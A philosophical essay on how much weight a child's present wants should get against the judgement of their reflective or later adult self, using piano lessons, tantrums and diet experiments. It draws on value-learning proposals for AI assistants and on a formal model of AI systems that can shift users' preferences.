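Adults often judge what happens to children by its effect on the adults they will become. Brennan's *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood* gives the example of health care decisions, which often rest on a child's future health and give little weight to how the child feels now. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, calls the philosophical version of this attitude the deficiency view, the idea that children are unfinished adults and childhood matters mainly as preparation. The rival special goods view is that children can enjoy some valuable things, such as free play and exploration, far more fully than adults can, and that success in adulthood can't fully make up for missing them.

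Gheaus notes that the state steps in if a parent never lets a child sleep when the child wants to, but hardly anyone criticises a parent who fills every hour with educational activities when the child wants to play. Someone who holds the deficiency view might call the second case excellent parenting, provided it produces a more successful adult.

We can reject that conclusion without deciding whether childhood has special goods. Aristotle thought that when we call a boy happy, we are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies in *Children and well-being* (2018) that a child with a painful illness may have excellent prospects after recovery, but the child's life is still going badly now.

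A parent who considers only the adult gives no weight to the child's dislike of practicing, and a rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Half an hour of piano practice a day for ten years comes to about 1,800 hours. Suppose the child dislikes each hour as much as an adult pianist enjoys an hour of playing, and that one in five children who have to continue becomes an adult who plays. That adult would have to play for about 9,100 hours, or half an hour a day for fifty years, for the enjoyment to make up for all five children's practice. The numbers are invented, few children hate every minute, and lessons may have other benefits.

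In *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, Skelton (2015) argues that a young child must be happy to be doing well, but that happiness isn't enough. If a child would be equally happy playing with friends or watching television this afternoon, with no difference in the long run, most parents would still think playing with friends was better for the child. Skelton also points out that young children have too few desires to cover everything that matters to their wellbeing. A toddler doesn't want a vaccination, and a baby doesn't want to learn to talk. So the enjoyment a child would get is a good reason to follow a present want, but satisfying every want would still leave out much of what the child needs.

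### How much should a tantrum count?

Frustration matters as well as enjoyment, and young children are often frustrated. In *Are toddler tantrums a serious ethical issue?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin imagines that his toddler wants to stop at the park. Stopping would leave Shevlin with a long, stressful evening of marking, and refusing would set off an intense 30-minute tantrum. If wellbeing consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, the toddler's misery should count as much as equal misery in an adult. Yet parents tend to treat tantrums as a normal nuisance, and sometimes as funny.

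One possible defence of the parents is that toddlers don't feel as bad as they look. Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, answers that if children simply cry more readily than adults, we would have to doubt their bursts of joy too. Misery is also still unpleasant when its cause is trivial, as with a boy in Tomlin's examples who cried because his parents correctly told him that his dinosaur was blue. Tomlin thinks that if we judged children as we judge adults, caring so deeply about such things would be another way for their lives to go badly.

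The toddler's distress should therefore count, but it is a poor measure of how good it would be to give in to the demand. Nothing anyone could do to the dinosaur would help the boy, whereas a hug or a nap might. The parent also has to consider what the toddler will learn. If stopping at the park today teaches the toddler that tantrums work, and leads to two more tantrums of the same length, then giving in increases the toddler's own misery. If it leads to none, the parent has a real reason to stop, perhaps for ten minutes, which the evening's marking would have to outweigh. A preference learner that measured the strength of a want by the strength of the protest would overvalue whatever children demand when they are tired.

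### Practice at choosing

Another reason to follow present wants is that children need to practise choosing. Gheaus describes the view that people can acquire a stable set of aims only by trying things out and eventually endorsing some of them. The boxes experiments provide some evidence that choosing helps on a smaller scale, since children who regretted their first choice were more likely to make a better one the next day. Practice works best when the consequences are small and arrive soon. Children can learn within a day from spending all their pocket money, but they may not find out for twenty years whether giving up the piano was a mistake.

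Adults also misread children's wants. A child who grabs the nearest sweets may have good reason to distrust the adult who promised more. Tomlin thinks that having been children makes adults overconfident about what childhood is like. He remembers being frightened at four when his father shaved off his beard, but whenever he tries to recall how it felt, he uses concepts he didn't have at the time.

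Sometimes, however, respecting what a child wants means overriding what the child picks. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points to a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, although they understand that this gets them only two. An adult who gave them the five anyway would override their choice but give them what they wanted. The case for respecting present wants is therefore stronger than the case for respecting momentary choices.

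### Infants who chose their own meals

An ambitious test of how well young children choose for themselves began in Chicago in the 1920s. Doctors at the time told mothers exactly what and how much to feed their children, and many children responded by refusing to eat. Clara Davis, a paediatrician, suspected that infants' own appetites might be a better guide. She recruited newly weaned infants aged six to eleven months, who had never tasted ordinary adult food and so had no habits or prejudices about it.

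The children lived in a nursery where they could choose from 33 plainly prepared, unseasoned foods. According to *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, an early account of the procedure, a nurse could pick up a spoonful only after the infant reached for a dish or pointed to it. If the infant opened their mouth, she put the food in without comment. Fifteen children eventually took part, and Davis followed two boys for four and a half years.

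Each child ate differently, and none chose the diet of mostly cereal and milk that doctors recommended. Davis reported that they all thrived. *Do young children instinctively know what to eat?* (Story and Brown, 1987) later examined the records of three infants and found that their nutrient intakes were well above the amounts recommended in 1980, with the possible exception of iron. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Here’s What Happened When a Doctor Fed Infants Whatever They Wanted*, the first infant arrived with severe rickets, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin D. He took cod liver oil, a source of the vitamin, at irregular intervals until the rickets healed, and never took it again.

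Davis thought the results pointed to an automatic mechanism that balances a child's diet. But she admitted that the experiment had a "trick", which was that every food on the list was wholesome. An infant who pointed at random would have eaten a varied and fairly healthy diet. The results are still informative, because a child who ate only meat, fish and eggs could have developed scurvy, and no child ate that narrowly for long enough to fall ill. A liking for variety would be enough to explain this, without any sense of which nutrients the body needs. The case of the boy with rickets is striking, but a single child is weak evidence for such a sense.

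Later research on how much children eat has a similar weakness. In *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake* (1991), Birch, Johnson and colleagues measured everything that 15 children aged two to five ate on six days. Each child's energy intake at a given meal varied by 34 per cent on average, but the daily total varied by only 10 per cent. They concluded that children make up for a large meal by eating less at the next. However, independent variations partly cancel out when added. Six meals of equal size, each varying independently by 34 per cent, would give a daily total that varied by $34/\sqrt{6}$, or about 14 per cent. In 2010, James Hanley and Jennifer Hutcheon simulated children whose meals were unconnected, and concluded that the belief in a strong compensation mechanism probably rests on a statistical mistake.

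Davis planned to repeat her experiment with processed foods on the menu, but the Depression ended her funding. The children would probably have chosen the foods they found tastiest. Nguyen, Girgis and Robinson (2014) found that four- and six-year-olds' and young adults' judgments of a food's taste strongly predicted whether they would choose it, even after accounting for how healthy they thought it was. Appetite is therefore a safer guide when someone has already removed sweets from the menu.

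Davis advised that adults should decide which foods to offer and let children decide what and how much to eat. Children can then act on their present wants, but only within a menu that someone else has chosen. An observer therefore can't judge how good a child is at choosing without knowing who set the menu. If a recommender offers a child only good programmes and the child chooses well, those choices are very little evidence of what the child would pick from other programmes.

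### A will that is still forming

A father lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas. If she insists on thin ones on a cold night and he can't persuade her otherwise, he makes her wear something warmer. If he did the same to his wife, she could fairly complain that he was treating her like a child. Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* uses this example to ask what justifies the difference. We give a child's opinion consultative force, meaning that adults should listen to it, but an adult's opinion about their own life has authority, meaning that it settles the matter.

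The usual justification for overruling children is that they choose badly. Schapiro finds this inadequate, because many adults also choose badly and we don't think that entitles us to overrule them. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, compared a child to an adult with a complicated legal problem. Both need good advisers, but on Cohen's view both should be free to ignore the advice.

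Schapiro answers that a young child's choices are not yet fully the child's own. She compares a child to a friend with severe depression who decides to leave a job she normally enjoys. We might feel entitled to stop the friend because she is not herself. Schapiro suggests that a child is "not yet herself". A child's beliefs and desires cause what she does, but she doesn't yet have the settled principles that would let her endorse it as her own decision.

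It is unclear where this stage ends. *What is a child*, from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, objects that some people over 21 lack a settled character and some under 17 have one. Schapiro also describes children's play as trying on different selves, which doesn't seem to fit most children over ten. The seven-year-old at the piano has more of a will than the two-year-old in pyjamas and less than a teenager.

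If Schapiro is right, overruling a two-year-old doesn't wrong her in the way that overruling an adult would. But this removes only one reason for following her wants. She still enjoys the bunny pyjamas, learns from choosing, and may know better than her father whether she is cold. Schapiro's defence of adult authority in general doesn't show that every use of it is sensible. The father has a good reason to forbid the thin pyjamas in January but none in July.

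Schapiro's view also makes it harder to rely instead on what the child would want on reflection. If the child has no settled will yet, reflection can't simply uncover one.

### What "on reflection" could mean

Theorists have defined reflective endorsement, or what a person would approve of if informed and calm, in several ways. Richard Brandt offered a strict version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant facts. Nobody tells the person what to value. If someone still wants to smoke after fully taking in what smoking does, the desire counts as rational.

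In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, an ill traveller who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie isn't thirsty, so asking what he would like for himself wouldn't help.

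Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where many people's wishes strongly agree and few others strongly disagree. In the simplest example, a man asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond, but he would want the other box if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky's proposal departs much further from people's present wants than Brandt's does, because it adds growth as well as knowledge.

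Stuart Armstrong's approach in *Learning (meta-)preferences* relies on the views people already have about their own preferences, which he calls meta-preferences. People often have motives they would rather not have, such as prejudice, and fail to meet their own standards for making decisions, such as sticking to a plan. An AI would start from what someone's behaviour suggests they want, and treat part of it as bias only if the person would, at some level, call it a bias. Higher-level preferences take precedence. For example, someone may believe that an option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice between the others, yet take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. If the largest slice were gone, they would no longer take the same slice, because it would now be the largest. On reflection, they would probably make an exception to their principle and keep the good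 manners.

All four versions work well for the sweets case if the six-year-old said at breakfast that the four sweets were worth the wait. The child can understand both options, and an observer only needs to correct for a temporary distortion. For longer decisions, the child may also lack the abilities that reflection requires.

### Too little change or too much

Suppose an adult tells the seven-year-old everything known about what happens to people who keep playing the piano and people who stop. The child listens and still wants to stop. The information has little effect because ten years is longer than the child has been alive, and a vivid description of playing for friends at thirty doesn't mean much to someone who has trouble imagining next summer.

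We could also imagine a more mature child, who has years of experience with long projects, knows what it is like to be good at something, and can compare a dull afternoon with a lasting skill. But this person is effectively an adult, and probably has an adult's tastes. In the drink case, the same procedure produces someone who wants coffee, which the actual child would spit out.

A simple model shows why it is hard to add only the maturity we need. Let $c$ be how unpleasant practice is, $b$ how good it will be to play as an adult, and $w$ how much weight the person can give to the distant future. The person wants to continue if $wb - c$ is positive.

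| Who is judging | $w$ | $c$ | $b$ | $wb - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child today | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | −2.8 |
| The same child, able to weigh the future | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| An adult who came to love music | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| An adult who never did | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

The second row corrects the child's judgement and leaves the child's tastes alone, but it relies on the 6 in the column for $b$, and a seven-year-old has no settled view of how good it would be to play the piano as an adult. The child's guess may mean very little. An adult's answer is either 9 or 1, depending on which adult we choose, and that choice decides the result.

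Theories of adult wellbeing have the same problem when applied to children. Skelton discusses Wayne Sumner's view that an adult's satisfaction with their life shows that the life is going well only if the adult is informed and autonomous. Sumner doesn't apply this test to young children, and Skelton agrees that it wouldn't work for them.

Tomlin's argument makes the second half of the dilemma more serious. Many philosophers think that different things are good for children and adults, as they are for caterpillars and butterflies. Tomlin argues that if this is true of the most basic goods, turning a child into an adult can't make the child better or worse off, because no common standard applies before and after. An imagined adult who approved of ten years of practice would then be judging by a standard that didn't apply to the child who had to do it. This conclusion doesn't follow if the same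 basic things are good at every age. Gheaus takes that position in *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society*, which rejects the idea that some goods are valuable only for children. Even on that view, an adult may badly misjudge how much a free afternoon is worth to a seven-year-old.

### An adviser who wants things for the child

Railton's version handles the drink case well. The fully informed adult adviser likes coffee but knows that four-year-olds hate it, and so would want the four-year-old to have Kool-Aid, or perhaps milk. So we can use an adult's knowledge without giving the child an adult's tastes.

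For this to work in the piano case, the adviser has to know how bad practice is for this child and how good playing would be later. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that any single person could have all the knowledge such comparisons need. To compare two lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But part of what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the alternatives, so nobody can know them all from the inside at once. Living through one life, forgetting it and then living through another doesn't clearly help, because the adviser would still have to compare the memories of both. Tomlin, for example, can't recover the fear he felt at four because he now thinks like an adult, and a perfectly informed adviser would think even less like a child.

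Sobel also worries that the adviser might look down on the actual person. Someone with perfect knowledge and reasoning might regard an ordinary life much as we would regard our own after a serious brain injury, and conclude that it was hardly worth living. A thought experiment by Tomlin suggests that adults could easily take this attitude to childhood. If people were normally adults all their lives, few would take a pill that gave them the abilities of a child for their last ten years, and we spend billions fighting illnesses with similar effects. An adviser who felt this way might want to get the child through childhood as fast as possible.

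Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the actual person should care what such an adviser wants. Taking in so much information would change someone's personality, and the original person might not share the resulting person's concerns. Calling the adviser "you, but fully informed" doesn't give their advice any authority. Rosati thinks the advice matters to someone only if it is formed under conditions that the person could accept as good ones for deciding what to care about.

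A six-year-old can meet Rosati's requirement in simple cases. Most six-year-olds would agree that they want to know what is in both boxes before choosing, and many would agree that it is better to decide when they aren't cross. They can't meaningfully agree to take advice from someone with thirty more years of experience, because they don't know what those years would do to them. Parents can accept the adviser on the child's behalf, but the adviser's authority then comes from the parents.

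### Stopping early

We might avoid the dilemma by limiting how far we idealise. A preference learner could correct only mistakes that the child would recognise once someone explained them. Yudkowsky's related idea of distance measures how hard it would be to explain to someone's present self why their extrapolated self wants something. *Learning (meta-)preferences* recommends staying close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about, partly in case the AI's model of them leaves out something important.

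This gives clear answers when a small correction is enough. The child who points at five treats will agree, once an adult explains it slowly, that they wanted the bigger tray. The child who takes two sweets may agree that they had meant to wait. With a modest limit, the child at the piano still wants to stop, so choosing that limit means following the present want. That may be reasonable, because the child can start lessons again at nine. It would be much less reasonable if the child wanted to stop learning to read.

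The limit still matters when the change is split into many small steps, each of which the child would accept. If every step leaves 95 per cent of a child's tastes unchanged, twenty steps leave only about 36 per cent unchanged. The order of the steps may matter too, because a child who first imagines performing at a concert may accept different next steps from one who first imagines a summer without practice.

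Meta-preferences offer a limit that comes from the child. A boy who says he wishes he didn't hit his sister when he is angry has given us a reason to discount what he wants in those moments. Nine-year-olds who pay to have their chocolate locked away may be doing something similar. But younger children have fewer such views and often borrow them from adults, as when a four-year-old says it's greedy to want more. Meta-preferences can also favour the present self. *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions that young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old, so a child's wish never to become boring like a grown-up would count against the adult's tastes.

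### Several versions of the same child

An assistant could consult several idealisations instead of looking for one correct one. Here are invented scores out of ten that four versions of the child might give to three plans.

| Version of the child | Practise daily for ten years | Stop for good | Short lessons with favourite songs, reviewed each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child today | 1 | 8 | 6 |
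| The same child, able to weigh the future | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| An adult who came to love music | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| An adult who never did | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

No plan beats another in all four rows, so a rule that requires complete agreement gives no answer. Yudkowsky's proposal tolerates some dissent, but a similar rule would still make it hard to choose between ten years of practice and stopping, because there are strong preferences on both sides. An average favours the short lessons, and so does a rule that picks the plan with the best worst score. Looking for a plan that no version strongly objects to is useful because it can turn up options that nobody considered while the argument was about continuing or stopping.

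If the short lessons aren't available, stopping has the higher average score, 5.5 to 4.5. But if we add a second adult who loves music, with the same scores as the first, continuing comes out ahead, 5.4 to 4.8, even though nothing about the actual child has changed. The worst-score rule isn't affected by duplicates, but it gives great power to whichever imagined version objects most. Someone still has to decide which versions to consult, and the versions themselves can't supply the reason for that choice. The long-term part of a person may prevail in most of these comparisons even when it shouldn't.

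### Beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes from problems like these that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so even a perfect record of what someone prefers leaves out why they prefer it. Correcting for ignorance or poor reasoning helps when a person is finding out what they wanted all along. It doesn't settle what an assistant should do when the person's values really change, because the old and new preferences may be equally well informed. Combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves requires deciding how much weight to give each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it is far from clear how to put ideal observers or coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

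One proposal is that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would be uncertain about what someone wants, help them make an informed choice, and admit that some options may be impossible to rank. It would leave room for their values to grow without manipulating them. It would still learn each user's preferences, but would treat them as information it needs to do its job well.

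This avoids having to imagine the child's views as an adult, and it fits how we judge carers. We judge a piano teacher by whether they noticed that the child was miserable, explained what the scales were for, and tried other music before giving up, not by whether they satisfied the preferences of the pupil's fully informed self. An assistant could do all of this without knowing what the child would want at thirty.

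The proposal is less helpful when the standards conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the parent and child disagree about whether ten years of compulsory lessons is an acceptable way to acquire a love of music. For hard choices, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to respect people's autonomy and stay neutral about which option is best. That suits an adult who can take the information and decide. If the seven-year-old can't yet weigh up the decision, a neutral assistant leaves it to the parent, who has to decide whether to pay for next term's lessons.

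## Endorsement by the later self

A parent who pays for another term of piano lessons despite the child's protests might say, "You'll thank me one day." The parent is appealing to future endorsement, the approval of the child's later self. This test is more practical than asking what a seven-year-old would want on reflection, because the later self will actually exist and we can ask them.

### A wager on the child's agreement

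The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, turned this thought into a limit on what parents may do. The argument has five steps:

1. Children lack some of the abilities that fully rational decisions require. For example, they find it hard to put off a pleasure for long.
2. Their choices can expose them to serious and permanent harm.
3. Parents may therefore restrict a child's freedom, and sometimes have a duty to do so.
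4. They may use this power only where they can expect the child to come to see that they were right.
5. A parent who restricts a child is therefore making a wager on the child's later agreement.

Dworkin calls this later agreement "future-oriented consent". A parent who makes a child brush their teeth will almost certainly get that consent later, but a father who keeps his daughter away from her friends because he likes quiet evenings probably won't.

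The fourth step is ambiguous about whether the child's actual later agreement justifies the restriction or a reasonable expectation of agreement is enough. If it takes actual agreement, parents can't know for decades whether they acted rightly, and a careless parent whose child ends up grateful will have acted rightly. If a reasonable expectation is enough, a parent can act rightly even if the child never agrees. A parent or an assistant that has to decide today can only use the second standard.

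That version needs a threshold, and Dworkin doesn't give one for children. For laws that restrict adults for their own good, he thinks it "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Taken literally, this makes wrongly restricting someone twice as bad as failing to prevent a ruin, so the state should step in only if it is more than two-thirds sure of being right. The threshold for a seven-year-old is presumably lower, but a one-in-five chance that a forced pupil will be grateful is too low on almost any view.

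"Consent" is also too strong a word for what the later self gives. Dworkin's example of real consent is Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens. The sailors had his permission because he gave it beforehand. The child at the piano has agreed to nothing, and approval at thirty can't give permission for what happened at seven; at most, it is evidence that the parent chose well.

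### When the restriction produces the approval

Ten years of music lessons may create the love of music that later leads the adult to approve of them. A parent who bets on that approval therefore has some control over the outcome.

Suppose the child rates stopping lessons at 3 and continuing at 0. The adult who stopped will rate stopping at 4, and the adult who continued will rate continuing at 6. The parent could also condition the child, through years of suggestion and reward, to love whatever happened, and the conditioned adult will rate the result at 10. The table adds invented ratings for the paths each person did not take. Everyone except the conditioned adult is assumed to find conditioning horrible.

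| Who is judging | Stop | Continue | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child today | 3 | 0 | −10 |
| The adult who stopped | 4 | 2 | −10 |
| The adult who continued | 1 | 6 | −10 |
| The conditioned adult | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If we follow what the child wants now, the child stops. Choosing the path that the resulting adult will approve of most leads us to conditioning. Dworkin's wager, taken on its own, also favours conditioning, because that option makes the child's later agreement most certain.

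Refusing to count approval that the restriction itself produced would also rule out the 6, since the lessons produced the taste behind it. Even the 4 comes from an adult whose tastes depend on what the child did with the free afternoons. Every adult's tastes depend partly on their upbringing, so excluding induced approval doesn't help until we can say why lessons are an acceptable way to shape a child and conditioning isn't.

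One answer is that lessons work through the child's understanding, because the child hears more in the music as they learn, while conditioning bypasses understanding. But a lot of ordinary upbringing bypasses it too. A parent who offers a small taste of broccoli every day is not giving the child reasons to like it, and few people object.

A better answer is that the pianist could have disapproved of the lessons. A pupil with a cruel teacher might later resent them, whereas the conditioned adult would approve of anything. Suppose lessons have an even chance of being good for a child, and that adults approve of good lessons 80 per cent of the time and of bad ones 20 per cent of the time. If an adult approves, the probability that the lessons were good rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A conditioned adult approves of both kinds every time, so the probability stays at 50 per cent, and the rating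 of 10 is no evidence that the conditioning was good. Approval is informative in the broccoli case, because a child who still finds it horrible after ten tastes will say so.

This explains why we can ignore the conditioned adult's approval without ignoring everyone's. It doesn't explain what makes lessons good for a child, and it would not bother a parent who cared only about producing a satisfied adult. Ordinary, unmanipulated gladness also sometimes fails to meet the standard it sets.

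### Being glad now and having chosen well

People often decide by asking which choice they will later be glad they made. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts with a case where this works. She will be glad tomorrow if she works on a paper tonight instead of going to the cinema, so she should work on it. The same reasoning clearly fails to justify taking a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them. Her later gladness would be unreasonable, as it is for the conditioned adult.

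Harman's more important claim is that the reasoning can fail even when the gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad the child exists. It doesn't follow that she should have the baby. Once she is a mother, she can admit her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still not wish she had, because she loves this particular child. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

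Harman makes a similar argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later they may reasonably be glad, because deafness has helped to make their child the person they love. Harman thinks they should still have chosen the implant, a view she acknowledges is controversial. But her objection to justifying the decision by their later gladness doesn't depend on that view. The parents' love for the adult can't be a reason for a choice they make before the baby has become that adult.

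The reasoning seems to rely on the principle that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A principle like this is plausible for beliefs. If I know that a careful version of me will believe tomorrow that it rained today, I should believe it now, since the facts about today's rain won't change. Preferences are different because they reasonably depend on whom we love and who we have become, and both change.

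In the piano case, a woman might be glad that her parents made her practise because she met her husband in a youth orchestra. She would be glad even if the practice had been miserable and she had hardly touched a piano since, so her gladness shows that she loves her husband. It would be much better evidence for the lessons if she were glad because playing had been one of the great pleasures of her life. A preference learner that had only her answer to "Are you glad you kept going?" would record the same answer in both cases.

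She might also have been glad if she had stopped, perhaps because she would have met someone else at football. Both adults in the table are content, with ratings of 4 and 6. When someone will be glad either way, the reasoning supports both options. Harman also rejects the conclusion that neither choice can then be wrong. The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, but having a baby now would still be a mistake.

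A person's later gladness about a choice is therefore most reliable when the choice is small, such as an evening's work, and leaves the person much the same. But parents tend to appeal to it for the choices that shape a child most, where it is least reliable.

### The claims of past desires

If a person's later desires matter before they exist, perhaps earlier desires still matter after they are gone. Derek Parfit discusses this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a man's strongest wish when he was young was to be a poet, and this wish did not depend on his continuing to have it. Now he has no interest in poetry. Most people think his old wish gives him no reason to write poems.

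But it is hard to explain why not. If the wish no longer counts because he no longer has it, then the wishes he will have at sixty don't seem to count yet. If all the times in a life count equally, the young man's wish should count too. Parfit used this problem to argue against theories on which rational people care equally about every part of their lives. It is just as much a problem for a parent who tells a seven-year-old that only the opinion they will have at thirty counts.

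One reply is that many desires are conditional on the person continuing to have them. A child who wants to be a train driver probably wouldn't want to become one after losing interest in trains, so nobody wrongs that child by letting the ambition go. But desires that express an ideal are often unconditional. Suppose a nine-year-old gives up meat because she thinks it's wrong to kill animals, and says that she never wants to eat it again, even if she stops caring about them. If her parents wear down her resolve and she becomes a contented meat-eater, her later approval doesn't answer her earlier objection, because she was afraid of changing in this way.

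The seven-year-old's dislike of scales is mostly conditional on finding them boring. The child has no objection to a future in which they enjoy practising, so the adult they become can reasonably set aside the old wish never to see a piano again. The hours of boredom still count, whatever the adult thinks of them now, because the child lived through them.

### Judging each life by the person who lives it

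We could compare the lives directly instead of asking what one self owes another. Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone deciding whether to marry who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, sets out such cases in a grid like the one above, with a row for each possible self and a column for each possible life. A positive number means the self favours that life, a negative number means the self is against it, and zero means the self is indifferent. Bykvist then asks which numbers determine how good each life is for the person.

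If we rely on the preferences the person actually ends up with, the best life depends on which one they choose. If the child continues, continuing was best, and if the child stops, stopping may have been best, so the rule doesn't help someone who is still deciding. We might instead add up each column, counting every possible self's preferences about every life. Bykvist objects that if someone would love a life while living it, the fact that they would have hated the idea of it in some other life shouldn't count against it.

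Bykvist's own proposal is to "think diagonally", which means looking only at how each self would feel about the life it is leading. In the piano case, the adult who stopped rates their own life 4 and the adult who continued rates theirs 6, so continuing is better.

Bykvist's rule can favour a life that every possible self ranks below the alternative. Suppose the adult who stopped would rate stopping at 0, meaning indifference, and continuing at −2, while the adult who continued would rate continuing at 6 and stopping at 8. Both adults prefer stopping, but the rule favours continuing by 6 to 0. Bykvist accepts this result, arguing that someone who likes their life is better off than someone who feels nothing about theirs. A critic could reply that it is strange to choose continuing for someone who would prefer stopping whichever life they led.

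When one self likes their life and another doesn't, the rule can rank them without comparing how strong their feelings are, because liking a life is better than being indifferent to it or disliking it. When both selves like their lives, as in the piano case, we also have to know that the pianist's 6 is a stronger feeling than the other adult's 4, and the two adults might just use the scale differently.

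Two assumptions in Bykvist's model limit how far it applies to children. The first is that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout any one life (Bykvist deals with changes over time elsewhere), so the child's ratings of 3 and 0 never enter the comparison. The second is that the attitudes already meet whatever standards of rationality and authenticity a good theory requires. The rule would select conditioning, at 10, without this second assumption, but to apply it we still have to explain what makes the pianist's taste authentic and the conditioned adult's not.

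### Averaging the selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of what their different selves value. With only the present child and the later adult, the value of an option $a$ is

$$V(a) = (1-w)\,u_{\text{now}}(a) + w\,u_{\text{later}}(a)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the adult whom option $a$ would produce. Stopping is then worth $3 + w$, continuing $6w$, and conditioning $-10 + 20w$. Stopping is best if $w$ is below 0.6, and continuing is best if $w$ is between 0.6 and about 0.71. Above that, conditioning wins, despite the child's horror of it. If the child minded conditioning less and rated it at −6, there would be no weight at which continuing was the single best option.

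An average can avoid the extremes of obeying the child and serving only the adult, but the result depends on the weight. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a paper about AI systems that change the values of the people they serve, credits Pettigrew with real progress but points to some difficulties. If people reconsider the weights at every decision, they may not stick to their plans. A parent who uses 0.65 this year will make the child continue, but if the parent uses 0.5 next year, the child will stop, after a year of dull practice that did little good for anyone. A person's present values may also already include some concern for their later self, so the average could count that concern twice.

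The selves also need a common scale. We could use something that both selves plausibly value equally as the unit. Suppose an afternoon at the beach is as good for the adult as for the child, but the child rates it at 1 and the adult at 2. We should then halve the adults' ratings, so that stopping gets 2 and continuing gets 3. Continuing now beats stopping only if $w$ is above 0.75, instead of 0.6. This correction depends on the assumption that the afternoon is equally good for both selves, which no record of the child's choices could confirm.

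Asking people for their ratings also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. A child who learned how the average worked could rate piano lessons at −1,000, and the adult, if anyone could ask them in advance, could answer with 1,000. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar contest between two possible selves and point out that it has no natural end.

### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argues for protecting the later self in a way that doesn't depend on that self's approval. He says children hold some rights "in trust". A seven-year-old can't yet choose a career or a religion but will have the right to do so as an adult, and other people can violate that right in advance by closing off the options. One of his examples is the American court case over Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14. Feinberg's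 concern is that those children would have had little chance to become anything but farmers, even though they might grow up happy on the farm.

Dworkin takes a similar idea from John Stuart Mill, who thought that the law shouldn't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that we may restrict people's freedom in order to preserve a wider range of freedom for them.

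The right to an open future deals with conditioning better than future endorsement does. The conditioned adult loves what happened but can no longer judge it differently, so their rating of 10 doesn't justify the conditioning. The right also explains why giving up reading is more serious than giving up the piano, since an adult who can't read has lost a large share of the options they might have wanted.

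Feinberg saw that the right can't require parents to be neutral, because whatever parents do influences their children's values. His answer was that children help shape themselves from early on, and that parents can respond to the temperament and interests a child already shows. On this view, it matters whether the seven-year-old sings around the house and hates only the scales, or has never shown any interest in music.

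Critics doubt that anyone can keep a child's future open in general. Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents can't preserve every option, and that a child who tries a little of everything may miss what comes from going deeply into one thing. An hour of piano practice helps keep a career in music possible, but the child can't spend that hour on football. Parents can't choose between options just by counting them, since playing the piano could count as one option or as hundreds, one for each piece. Deciding which options matter most requires some view of what makes a life go well, and Feinberg's right to an open future was supposed to let parents avoid imposing such a view.

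The right is therefore most useful as a protection against closing off large and important parts of a child's life. It is much less useful for deciding whether this child should play for another year.

### When a machine can change the values that judge it

Carroll and colleagues put the parent's problem into mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, a model with a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic reward version adds a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in, each with its own reward function:

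$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle \qquad\qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The rule $T$ now gives the joint probability of the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the next cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, so an action can change both. $R_\theta$ is the rating a person in state $\theta$ would give a step, even one taken when they were in a different state. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model doesn't by itself distinguish learning something from a change of taste.

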